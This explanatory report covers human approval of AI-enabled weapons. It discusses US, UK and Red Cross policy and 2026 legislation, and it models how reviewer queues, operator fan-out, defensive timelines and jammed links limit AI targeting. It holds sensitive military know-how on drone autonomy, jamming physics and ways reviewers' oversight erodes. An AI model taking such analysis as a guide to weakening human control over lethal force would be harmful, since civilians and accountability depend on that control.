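# Human approval of AI-enabled weapons and how it limits the value of the AI inside them

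## What a human in the loop is and what current rules require

A weapon system has a human in the loop if it cannot attack until a person approves that attack. The phrase matters most for weapons that use artificial intelligence, because software can now do much of the work that leads up to an attack, such as searching hours of video for vehicles, labeling and ranking them, and steering a munition toward one of them. The United States, which in 2012 adopted the world's first policy on autonomous weapons, has no general requirement for a human in the loop. Officials in many countries use the phrase to describe their policy, and listeners often take it for a legal requirement.

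### One attack, step by step

Suppose a reconnaissance drone is filming farmland thirty kilometers behind an enemy's front line. A recognition program scans each frame and marks a shape at the edge of an orchard. This step, detection, finds an object without establishing what it is. In the next step, identification, the program compares the shape with its training examples and returns a label, such as "mobile air-defense launcher", and a score for how well they match. An analyst may disagree with the label after looking at the same image or comparing it with an intercepted radio signal.

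If the label stands, the software adds the launcher to a list of proposed targets, usually with a rank and sometimes with a suggestion of which drone or gun could reach it. Each target the AI proposes is called a nomination. At the approval step, a commander or an officer acting for one accepts or rejects the nomination. That person has to judge whether the object really is a launcher, whether the law of war permits attacking it, and how many civilians the attack would endanger.

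Engagement is the attack itself. An operator launches a munition, and AI is often used again here, since the munition may carry its own camera and software to track the target during the last seconds of flight. The last step is damage assessment, in which a drone films the orchard again, software may compare the pictures from before and after, and a person decides whether to strike a second time.

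Embedded intelligence is the AI built into a weapon or its targeting software, which detects, identifies, ranks or tracks targets. In the orchard example it works at every stage except approval, but real operations still use more people. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike. One small drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, takes three to six people: the pilot, an operator watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine, but they assist this crew more than they replace it.

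Decision-support systems in the sequence propose targets or courses of action to a person but do not release weapons themselves. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, began as one such system. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a program of record, which gives it an established place in the defense budget.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, a person activates the system and cannot step in afterward. In practice, the three arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing.

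| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing | If the link to the person fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each attack | No attack | No new attack |
| On the loop | Watches and can stop an attack | The attack goes ahead | The attack can go ahead unsupervised, unless the designers made the system hold fire |
| Out of the loop | Activates the system | The attack goes ahead | No change |

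A single weapon can move quickly between these rows. The US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended ships against missiles and aircraft since 1980, is normally under an operator's direct control. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode, in which it fires faster than anyone could direct it. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, uses the gun to show that human judgment and automatic fire can coexist, because a commander has authorized the ship's defense and an operator has chosen when to hand over control.

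US policy classifies weapons differently, by who selects the target. A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Most guided missiles are semi-autonomous, because an operator selects the target, such as a ship, and the missile then steers itself to it.

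The term "target groups" can be read broadly. An operator who selects "the launchers in this valley" rather than a single launcher leaves the weapon to identify which objects are launchers. The wider the description, the closer a semi-autonomous weapon comes to an autonomous one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that there is no agreed international definition to settle such cases.

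Campaigners and some governments prefer a broader standard called meaningful human control. Broadly, it requires that a person understand a use of force and be able to direct or stop it, though its supporters disagree about the details. An approval button would not meet this standard if the person pressing it did not know what the target was.

### Two limits on what the AI can add

The approval step takes time and depends on communications. If software identifies the launcher in two seconds and an officer takes three minutes to approve the strike, a program twice as fast saves one second out of 182. If the officer is somewhere else, the request and the reply must travel over a link that an enemy can jam. Bondar and Mande call this dependence the tether. Most drones need a continuous connection to fly, navigate and attack, and electronic warfare, terrain or distance can cut it.

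The other limit is what the person can judge. An output is assessable if a person, with the evidence and time available, can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones better than by chance. A trained analyst can assess a sharp picture of a launcher. A score computed from months of phone records that marks one resident of an apartment block as a militant may not be assessable, even if it is correct. The officer can still press "approve" or "reject", but this adds delay and little supervision.

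Easing either limit also tightens the other. Giving the officer more time means more checking but a slower attack, while a deadline of a few seconds can make it impossible to assess an output that someone could have assessed with more time.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's rule on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and a successor, Kathleen Hicks, signed a revised version in January 2023. The core requirement is unchanged, according to the department's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

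The directive does not use the words "human in the loop." Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor whose former Pentagon office wrote the 2023 revision, says the omission was intentional. He says human judgment means an informed human decision before the use of force, which can come well before any particular target appears. He gives the example of a future air-to-air missile fired where no communications work. A commander has authorized the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then turns on its seeker, searches with a computer-vision program and attacks what it finds. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz argues that the commander's and operator's decisions provide the human judgment, as they do for a radar-guided missile today, and that the only change is a smarter seeker.

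A harder example is an uncrewed aircraft ordered to attack enemy bombers. Here too, Horowitz holds that the commander who sent the aircraft has exercised judgment and remains accountable, provided that testing has shown the software can identify the bombers accurately. An autonomous tank would need much closer oversight because a ground battlefield contains so many kinds of objects and people. The "appropriate" level of judgment therefore depends on the weapon and how cluttered its surroundings are.

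Many people wrongly believe that the directive requires a human in the loop. One reason, Horowitz observes, is that senior officials sometimes depart from official policy when they speak. Another is that the phrase has two meanings. It can mean that a person approves the mission and sends the forces, which is always true, or that a person approves each shot, which is not always true. A speaker who has the first meaning in mind can truthfully say there is a human in the loop, but an audience thinking of the second will believe the directive requires a person to approve each shot. Horowitz would drop the loop vocabulary altogether because it suggests continuous oversight, which even ordinary guided weapons lack.

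The confusion persisted a year later. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that in June 2026 a Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That misdescribes the directive's text, and is defensible only in the loose sense that someone authorized the operation. Horowitz worries that such statements lead officers to think autonomous weapons are forbidden and so slow the weapons' development. They can also falsely reassure the public about a safeguard that no rule guarantees.

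The United States has also consistently opposed the term "meaningful human control," arguing that it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive, let alone unguided ones. The objection is fair if the term is read literally, since nobody supervises an artillery shell in flight. But a gunner who fires a shell at a known position has chosen what it will hit, while an operator who launches a missile to search for its own target has left part of that choice to software. The comparison with older weapons therefore does not settle how much of the choice a person may leave to software.

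The directive does require that all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be tested to see whether they work as intended. Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Systems that defend bases and ships are exempt from this senior review, as are non-lethal systems. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that as of 2019, seven years after the directive was issued, no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review.

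The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) contained one rule specifically about the communications link. If an uncrewed platform carrying a semi-autonomous weapon loses contact, the weapon must not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already chosen. A designer who wants a drone to keep finding new targets under jamming has to build an autonomous weapon and accept the review that comes with it.

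A congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines for responsible AI. The projects it surveyed included weapons with target recognition (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### British and Red Cross formulations

In its 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the system in real time or by setting limits on it before it operates. The ministry declined to require real-time supervision in every case, because a ship under attack by very fast missiles may have to fire before anyone can react. British and US policies are worded differently but are similar in substance.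 Both let the level of human involvement vary with the circumstances, and neither requires approval of each attack.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon in its 2021 position as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The user therefore does not know exactly whom or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Because of this uncertainty, the ICRC recommends banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and those that target people. For all others, it recommends limits on the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the presence of civilians, together with human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off in time.

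These positions treat Horowitz's missile very differently. The American directive allows it if testing shows that it works and a commander has authorized its use. A missile that hunts only military aircraft in a confined area might be acceptable in principle under the ICRC's recommendations, but having no way to stop it would count against it. Even the ICRC does not ask that a person approve every attack. Governments have debated these standards at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty.

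### The 2026 memorandum and the overdue revision

President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, 2026. It is meant to speed the adoption of AI across the military and intelligence agencies, and it replaces the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and commanders remain accountable for their use. It also requires that no company be able to disable or materially alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

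Controllability requires that people can watch how a system runs and what results it produces, and can "take corrective action as needed". A human in the loop would satisfy this definition, as would a human on the loop. Because the definition does not say when correction must happen, a commander who reviews yesterday's strikes and has engineers adjust the software before tomorrow's could also claim to meet it, even though the correction comes too late to affect yesterday's strikes. Approval before an attack is therefore only one of several ways to meet the definition.

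The same memorandum gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. Gallego (2026) asked what would protect service members and allies if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

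The deadline was September 3, but as far as public reporting shows, the Pentagon had not published a revised directive by early December 2026, so the 2023 version is the latest public text. It is unknown whether officials have finished a revision without releasing it. Meanwhile, at the end of September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters that will use these weapons and is meant to bring together the military's scattered drone programs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command's initial operations.

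### Human judgment in the 2027 defense bill

Congress may put part of the directive into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense bill with a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the framework repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and begins to specify what it requires. Systems would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene in or end an operation, and would need fail-safes that return them to manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The military would log failures and near misses in a central repository. The draft also bars using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

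Most of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that parts of the language came from a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted people to keep authority over lethal force. The committee also largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for lethal autonomy and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

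A supervisor who can halt the system would meet these requirements, so the draft describes a human on the loop and does not require one in the loop. It could still be stricter than the directive on one point, because the duty to provide a means of intervention, read literally, would be hard to meet with a missile that nobody can recall after launch. How strict the duty is in practice would depend largely on exemptions and on how the Pentagon applied the wording.

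A House Armed Services subcommittee text also included a section on updating policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, and the full House passed its defense bill on July 22. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) announced the release of the text negotiators had agreed on. The announcement doesn't list any of the bill's provisions. The June framework has no legal force until both chambers pass that text and the president signs it.

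### Whether targeting software counts as a weapon

All of these rules depend on which parts of the process count as the weapon. In the orchard, the munition flew to a target that an officer had approved, so it counts as semi-autonomous at most and does not trigger the senior review for autonomous weapons. But the recognition program had already sorted through everything the drone filmed and shown the officer one launcher. If that launcher was actually a grain truck, the program made the error well before anyone chose a munition.

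Bondar and Mande want the directive to cover that earlier step. They point out that it defines an autonomous weapon by its function, selecting and engaging targets, and not by what the system is made of. But officials read it as a rule about drones and missiles. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets to dozens of drones and determines when each one strikes could perform that same function. They therefore propose defining an autonomous weapon as any agent, whether inside a munition or running as the software that commands munitions, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. They add that the June 2026 memorandum already treats AI as a stack of layers and assigns accountability at every level of command, so a definition limited to munitions would leave out the layer where the decision to strike takes shape.

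The new definition would not cover a decision-support system like the one in the orchard as long as a person approves each nomination, because the software does not engage anything without further intervention. Bondar and Mande expect that to change soon, as the software begins to run without an operator in the loop. But they also write that the directive would then cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That much larger class could include programs that only translate intercepted messages or rank intelligence reports, and a senior review built for a few new weapons a year would be hard to apply to software that changes every month.

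Others, including Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argue for the smaller change of tightening the directive's existing terms. Neither approach alone covers software that narrows the list of possible targets before a person gives the final approval. Testing rules for decision-support systems could cover it without classifying those systems as weapons. The Senate committee's requirement to keep records of how a system selected its targets could also cover it, because investigators could then trace a mistaken strike back to the grain truck and its label.

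## How human approval limits the speed and number of engagements

The time between the arrival of sensor data and the release of a weapon is the sum of three parts:

*T* = *M* + *L* + *H*

*M* is machine time, which the AI spends detecting, identifying and ranking the target. *L* is link time, which the request takes to reach the reviewer and the answer takes to come back. *H* is human time, which consists of the wait for the reviewer's attention and the review itself.

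Suppose the machine takes 60 seconds, the link 2 and the reviewer 30, so that an engagement takes 92 seconds. An AI ten times faster would cut machine time to 6 seconds and the total to 38, making the whole process about 2.4 times faster. Even an AI that took no time would leave 32 seconds, so further gains in machine speed could save at most six more seconds. A reviewer who took 20 seconds instead of 30 would save ten. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer engineering, which says that speeding up one part of a job cannot bring the total below the time the other parts take. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, applies the same reasoning to the military decision cycle. It argues that AI can shrink the steps before the decision almost to nothing, but the cycle runs at human speed as long as a person decides.

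The 30 seconds in this example hold only if the reviewer is free when the nomination arrives.

### What happens when nominations queue

Nominations rarely arrive at even intervals. A drone may cross empty fields for ten minutes and then pass a column of vehicles. The simplest model of such a queue, which engineers call M/M/1, has one reviewer, nominations that arrive at random, and reviews of random length. If the reviewer can clear μ nominations a minute and λ arrive, the mean time to clear one, including the wait, is

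*W* = 1 / (μ − λ)

A reviewer who averages 30 seconds has a capacity of two a minute.

| Nominations arriving per minute | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to clear one | Mean number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1 minute | 1 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 2 minutes | 3 |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 minutes | 9 |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 minutes | 19 |
| 2.0 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

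The times climb so steeply because a reviewer cannot use quiet periods to get ahead on later work. A burst of work leaves a backlog that the reviewer can clear only in later gaps, and at 95% load there are few gaps.

An AI that finds more targets therefore lengthens the queue. At 1.8 nominations a minute, the engagement above takes 362 seconds on average, including five minutes of human time and 60 seconds of machine time. If new software cuts machine time to zero but also finds enough extra targets to raise the rate to 1.9 nominations a minute, the average engagement takes 602 seconds, four minutes longer than before.

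If the software proposes more than two targets a minute, the reviewer can't keep up and the backlog keeps growing. At four a minute, the reviewer still clears only 120 an hour, and the backlog grows by another 120 an hour. The extra nominations can still have some value, since good ranking lets the reviewer spend those 120 reviews on the most important targets, but they don't increase the number of targets reviewed.

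The model is crude and can overstate or understate the delay. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the mean time at 1.8 a minute would drop from 5 minutes to 2.75. If targets appeared in clusters, as vehicles in a convoy do, it would rise. Adding reviewers helps most. A second reviewer sharing the same queue would cut the mean time from 5 minutes to about 38 seconds, because two people are seldom both busy at that load. The steep part of the table mainly shows the risk of running one reviewer close to capacity.

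### How many reviewers a force needs

If a headquarters receives 1,000 nominations a day and spends ten minutes on each, it has 10,000 minutes of review to do, enough to keep about seven people busy every minute of the day. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. At 70% load, the headquarters needs about ten reviewers on duty at any moment. Filling those ten seats in eight-hour shifts takes 30 people a day, not counting cover for illness or leave.

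An army can readily supply thirty trained officers, which counts against the idea that approval sets a hard ceiling. But the number of officers needed rises in proportion to the number of targets the AI proposes. Software that proposed 5,000 targets a day would require 50 seats. A commander who kept only ten seats would leave two minutes to review each nomination instead of ten.

### What a shorter review costs

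A queue gives reviewers a strong incentive to hurry. If the reviewer in the table cuts the average review from 30 seconds to 15, capacity doubles to four nominations a minute. With 1.8 nominations arriving each minute, the mean time to clear one falls from five minutes to 27 seconds. Shorter reviews save the most time when the queue is longest, which is also when a commander is most likely to be pressing for results.

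How much a shorter review loses depends on what the reviewer has to find out. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed in a 2026 policy paper that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, which would let one reviewer approve up to 720 attacks an hour. The group argues that people cannot form even a minimal picture of a situation in less than roughly three seconds, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. One of the two studies it cites for this tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory. Taking in the traffic around a car is much simpler than judging whether a barn hides a launcher and who lives next door, so seven seconds may be enough to register what is on the screen but far too little to assess it. The group calls five seconds a conservative minimum that does not guarantee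 real oversight.

People under pressure may also find other ways to clear the backlog. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, expect three in their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. Officers may bundle many nominations into a single decision, accept the AI's recommendations without the checks that procedure demands, or change the software's settings so that fewer decisions reach them, for example by lowering the priority of some or letting the AI handle more of them alone. All three raise the number of attacks without adding any review. For example, an officer who approves a package of 20 targets in ten minutes spends an average of 30 seconds on each.

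The essay rests on psychology and a few wartime accounts, and it underrates the most obvious remedy, more staff. It discusses asking for help, but argues that in the worst conditions everyone would be overwhelmed at once. That seems right for a sudden attack but less convincing for a campaign of many weeks, in which a headquarters can see its backlog growing and send for more people.

### How many vehicles one operator can supervise

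Researchers in robotics have studied the same limit by counting vehicles instead of decisions. Their measure is fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities:

Fan-out = (*NT* + *IE*) / *IE*

Neglect tolerance (*NT*) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator ignores it. Interaction effort (*IE*) is roughly how long the operator must then spend on it. If a robot runs unattended for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is ten, meaning one operator can handle ten such robots.

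Better software can raise or lower the fan-out, the number of armed drones one person can supervise, depending on what it improves. A drone that needs approval before it attacks requires attention whenever it finds a target. If better recognition software finds one after four minutes instead of nine, the fan-out falls from ten to five. Better navigation software raises the fan-out because the drone can fly longer without help.

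Olsen and Wood tested the idea in their 2004 paper *Fan-out* with eight people who raced one another for cash prizes. Each had 18 simulated robots and had to find ten targets hidden in a maze. An average of 1.46 robots were active at any moment when the robots stopped at the first obstacle, 2.94 when they could bounce off obstacles, and 5.11 when they planned a path around whatever lay nearby. The path-planning robots averaged 9.09 in a maze with fewer obstacles.

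When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times faster, fan-out (the number of robots one operator kept active) fell from 4.44 to 1.62, because faster robots run into trouble sooner. The ground the robots covered, estimated roughly by multiplying the number of active robots by their speed, increased only about 1.8 times, because the operator was no faster than before.

The basic formula leaves out the time a robot spends waiting for its operator. Cummings and Mitchell added that waiting time, *WT*, to the time the operator spends interacting with a vehicle, *IT*:

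Fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

The researchers then measured the waits in a simulation. Twelve people, nine of them serving officers or officer trainees, each supervised four armed drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defenses. Each person completed one session with seven unexpected changes of plan and another with 13. Three people used each of the four versions of the software. The most automated version armed and fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

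Operators took an average of 82 seconds to solve a drone's problem once they turned to it. When two drones needed help together, the second waited another 35 seconds. The longest delays, averaging 264 seconds, occurred when the operator had not noticed that a drone needed help. Including these waits lowered the estimated number of drones one person could handle by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The reduction was 36% even for the version that acted unless the operator objected. Operators struggled most with a version that highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. They focused so much on improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones and could not control even the four they had.

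These percentages are rough because only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying them to other tasks. But the unnoticed problems show that the queueing formula is optimistic in assuming that the reviewer turns to the next nomination as soon as the last one is done. An alert for each nomination would prevent some of these lapses, though an operator who gets many alerts can miss one.

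*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed nine experimental results. Operators managed four or five vehicles when software helped with navigation and a person approved its mission decisions. The number rose to between eight and twelve when the software could act on either navigation or mission decisions unless a person objected.

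The main limit on the operators with four or five vehicles may have been navigating, which an approval rule does not require anyone to do, so dropping approval may not explain why the number of vehicles doubled. The highest figure in the review's table, twelve, comes from a study of Tomahawk cruise missiles in which the operator still approved mission decisions and the missiles did all their own flying and navigating. The evidence is loose, since all the studies used simulators and the review assigned the levels of automation afterward. Still, it suggests that a force can greatly raise the number of vehicles per operator before it has to change the approval step.

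### From a dozen vehicles to a hundred

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines field exercises that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in mock towns at military training sites. One commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed a swarm of about 100 ground and air vehicles. The commander loaded a prepared mission plan, triggered its phases, and called up tactics such as "surveil this building". A dispatcher program chose which vehicles to send.

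Wearable sensors tracked the commanders' workload. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says the workload often passed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commanders completed their missions. One person can therefore supervise 100 vehicles in this way. But the vehicles recognized hostile objects by reading coded tags, so hazards were already labeled when they appeared on the commander's display. The commanders didn't have to decide from a blurred picture whether a man on a roof was a fighter, the kind of judgment that takes up most of the time in a real approval.

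*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) compared two ways of herding 25 simulated agents into a pen. People who steered through a helper robot that worked like a sheepdog got 20 of them in on average, compared with ten by direct remote control. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people to watch seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones and name the color of one that vanished. Adding two or four drones from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it. When the number of drones fell slightly, people still tended to report a heavier workload than the new number alone would explain.

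The task was artificial, as its designers say, because software could report a missing drone. The result on sudden increases still matters for approval, since nominations tend to come in bursts. Staffing for the daily average would leave reviewers weakest during a burst. Hunt and colleagues also hold that there is no single limit on how many drones a person can manage, because the limit depends on the task and the controls.

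The Chinese state electronics company CETC says that one person can control 96 drones, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that one soldier could control more than 200, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026). But *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research body, says that in practice today's technology amounts to one operator running several platforms, and that neither side in Ukraine has used true swarms at any meaningful scale.

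Approving attacks by 200 drones is also a very different workload from controlling them. Suppose each drone proposes one target every 30 minutes and a person takes 30 seconds to review each proposal. The 200 drones would then propose nearly seven targets a minute, but the person could review only two. However well the swarm flies itself, that person could keep up with at most 60 drones, or 42 if reviews took up only 70% of their time.

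### Defenses that fire before anyone could approve

A ship or base under attack may be destroyed while waiting for approval, whereas a late approval in the earlier cases does some harm but leaves the reviewer's side intact. A missile flying at 600 meters a second crosses the last 1.5 kilometers in 2.5 seconds, less than the three seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation treats as the minimum a person needs to form any picture of a situation. Small drones are slower, but defenders often spot them late. A drone that flies at 40 meters a second and is first seen 600 meters away arrives in 15 seconds, perhaps with several others.

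Phalanx and two other American systems handle this by letting an operator approve a type of engagement in advance:

| System | What it does in automatic mode | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Searches, tracks and fires at objects whose speed and course fit an incoming threat | When to switch the mode on, and when to hold fire |
| Aegis, the combat system of US cruisers and destroyers | Fires missiles at any track that meets criteria the crew has set, such as speed, altitude and direction | The criteria, when to activate them, and whether to stop an engagement |
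| Patriot, the US Army's air-defense missile system | Classifies tracks and engages those it rates as threats unless an operator intervenes | Whether to use automatic mode, which aircraft to protect, and whether to veto a shot |

Aegis and Patriot, like Phalanx, also have modes in which a person must order each engagement. The automatic mode removes approval from *H* because the crew gives it earlier, when they have time to think, but they no longer judge each object individually. That is easier to accept over open sea, where few things fly toward a ship at missile speed, than over a city with an airport.

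Under a veto, the system fires unless the operator objects in time, so the time limit restricts the review rather than the attack. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that Patriot operators in Iraq in 2003, where the system shot down friendly aircraft, had about 15 seconds to object. Americans for Responsible Innovation puts the time from detection to impact in one of those cases at under ten seconds. Suppose ten tracks appear at once and the operator has 15 seconds, enough to check three at five seconds each. If each shot needs approval, the other seven targets get through unopposed, whereas under a veto the system fires at them without review.

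Even the proposal for a mandatory five-second review exempts defensive systems that must respond without delay, and it lets commanders waive the rule when a mission requires it. The defensive exemption needs clear limits, because a drone that hunts enemy launchers before they can fire could also pass as a time-critical defensive system.

### Whether approval is the slowest step

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about autonomous weapons, argues in a passage quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation that for many uses a person could stay in the loop without much delay, because modern missiles steer themselves and the person only has to authorize the target. Collecting the intelligence, checking the law and moving a weapon into range usually take far longer than pressing a button to approve the strike. Actual strikes commonly take several hours, so Cummings and Mitchell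 ran their simulation several times faster than real time to fit one into half an hour.

Human approval adds little to the time a single planned strike takes. With two hours of surveillance and flight time added, the 92-second example takes 7,292 seconds. Removing the review would save 30 seconds, or 0.4%, while an instant AI would save 60 seconds, or 0.8%. By the same reasoning, the speed of the software also matters little for such a strike.

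Part of the argument also depends on whether legal review counts as part of human approval. In legal review, a person judges whether an attack is lawful, which is much of what approval is for. Listing it separately makes approval seem to take only a moment. If a lawyer and a commander together spend 20 minutes on a strike, all 20 minutes should count as human time.

Even a short step can limit how many attacks a force can make. Surveillance, planning and flight can proceed for dozens of targets at once, but if one officer must review every nomination and takes ten minutes on each, the force gets at most six approvals an hour, whether the rest of the process lasts three hours or three minutes. A shortage of weapons can set an even lower limit. A force with munitions for 100 strikes a day needs about 1,000 minutes of review, somewhat more if reviewers reject many nominations, and one seat filled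 around the clock could cover most of that. More approvals would not let such a force make more strikes. Approval limits the number of attacks only when the AI proposes more attacks than reviewers can clear and the force has the weapons to carry out more than they clear. Large numbers of cheap drones make that more likely.

They also shorten the steps that used to make the delay hard to notice. If a munition is already circling over the orchard when the software recognizes the launcher, it needs almost no more flight time, and the drone's camera has just supplied the intelligence. The engagement then takes about 92 seconds again, and the review accounts for a third of that time.

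## What AI on board a weapon can do when a distant person must approve

The 92-second engagement allows two seconds for the link between the munition and the reviewer, which is reasonable while the link works. When the link fails, *L* has no upper limit, and a weapon that needs approval cannot attack a new target, however quickly its software finds one.

### What has to travel over the link

The reviewer needs a picture of the object, its position, the time of the picture and some view of the surroundings. The reply must identify the approved object, because a bare "yes" is dangerous when there are three trucks in the picture. It also needs an electronic signature so that an enemy cannot forge it.

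The Russian Lancet, a munition that can circle while its crew looks for a target, works roughly this way. As CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes it, a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station. The crew there selects the target and sends the munition coordinates and selected images, either before launch or before the final approach. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies.)

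Steering a drone remotely requires a much better link than reviewing a still image for approval. A drone flying at 30 meters a second covers 15 meters during a half-second delay, so a pilot needs continuous, nearly instant video. A 100-kilobyte image takes 16 seconds to cross a poor link of 50 kilobits a second, while even modest video might need 20 times that capacity. Software that flies the drone and sends back only images of what it finds can therefore work over a weaker link without changing the approval rule, although a still image does not show whether people are walking toward a target vehicle.

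### How jamming, terrain and distance break it

A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the operator's antenna is 30 kilometers from the drone and a jammer of equal power is one kilometer from it, the jammer's signal arrives 900 times as strong. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency recover only part of that difference. The drone's video may still reach the operator, because the jammer is much farther from the operator's receiver than from the drone. The operator can then see the target clearly but be unable to approve the attack.

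Hills and trees block the signal too, and over long distances so does the curvature of the Earth. The greatest distance at which two antennas can reach each other over flat ground is roughly

*d* = 4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

with *d* in kilometers and the two heights in meters. With a ten-meter mast at the front line, a drone over the orchard thirty kilometers away loses contact below about 17 meters. A munition diving from above gets that low only in the last moment. One that flies low all the way, to avoid air defenses, may lose contact long before it reaches the orchard.

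Reuters reported in November 2025 that jamming was everywhere on the front in Ukraine. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described a 20-kilometer strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank, and said there was "absolutely no way" to hit it without AI guidance.

### Which on-board functions need approval

Most of what AI does on board a weapon does not involve choosing what to attack, and an approval rule leaves it alone.

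| Function | What the software does | Does it need approval when it acts? | What it can do after the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation without GPS | Works out the drone's position from the ground below | No | Continue |
| Stabilization | Corrects for wind and steadies the camera | No | Continue |
| Detection | Marks objects that may be targets | No, but attacking one does | Continue, though nobody receives the nominations |
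| Holding a lock | Follows an object that a person chose and steers toward it | No, the person has already approved | Complete the attack |
| Finding the target again | Searches for the chosen object after losing sight of it | Unclear | Depends on how far the earlier approval extends |
| Choosing a new target | Picks an object that no person has chosen | Yes | Nothing, even if it has found a valid target |

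To navigate, Ukrainian drones compare roads, rivers and the shape of the land with satellite images stored on board, according to a ministry account reported by Euromaidan Press, and no one has to approve each change of course.

Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood, uses simple target-lock software. Once the operator designates a target, the software follows a moving, high-contrast patch in the picture and corrects the flight path, even if the signal drops. CSIS notes that the software doesn't classify what it follows as a tank or a truck. It could therefore switch to another vehicle that crosses in front, and nothing on board would detect the mistake.

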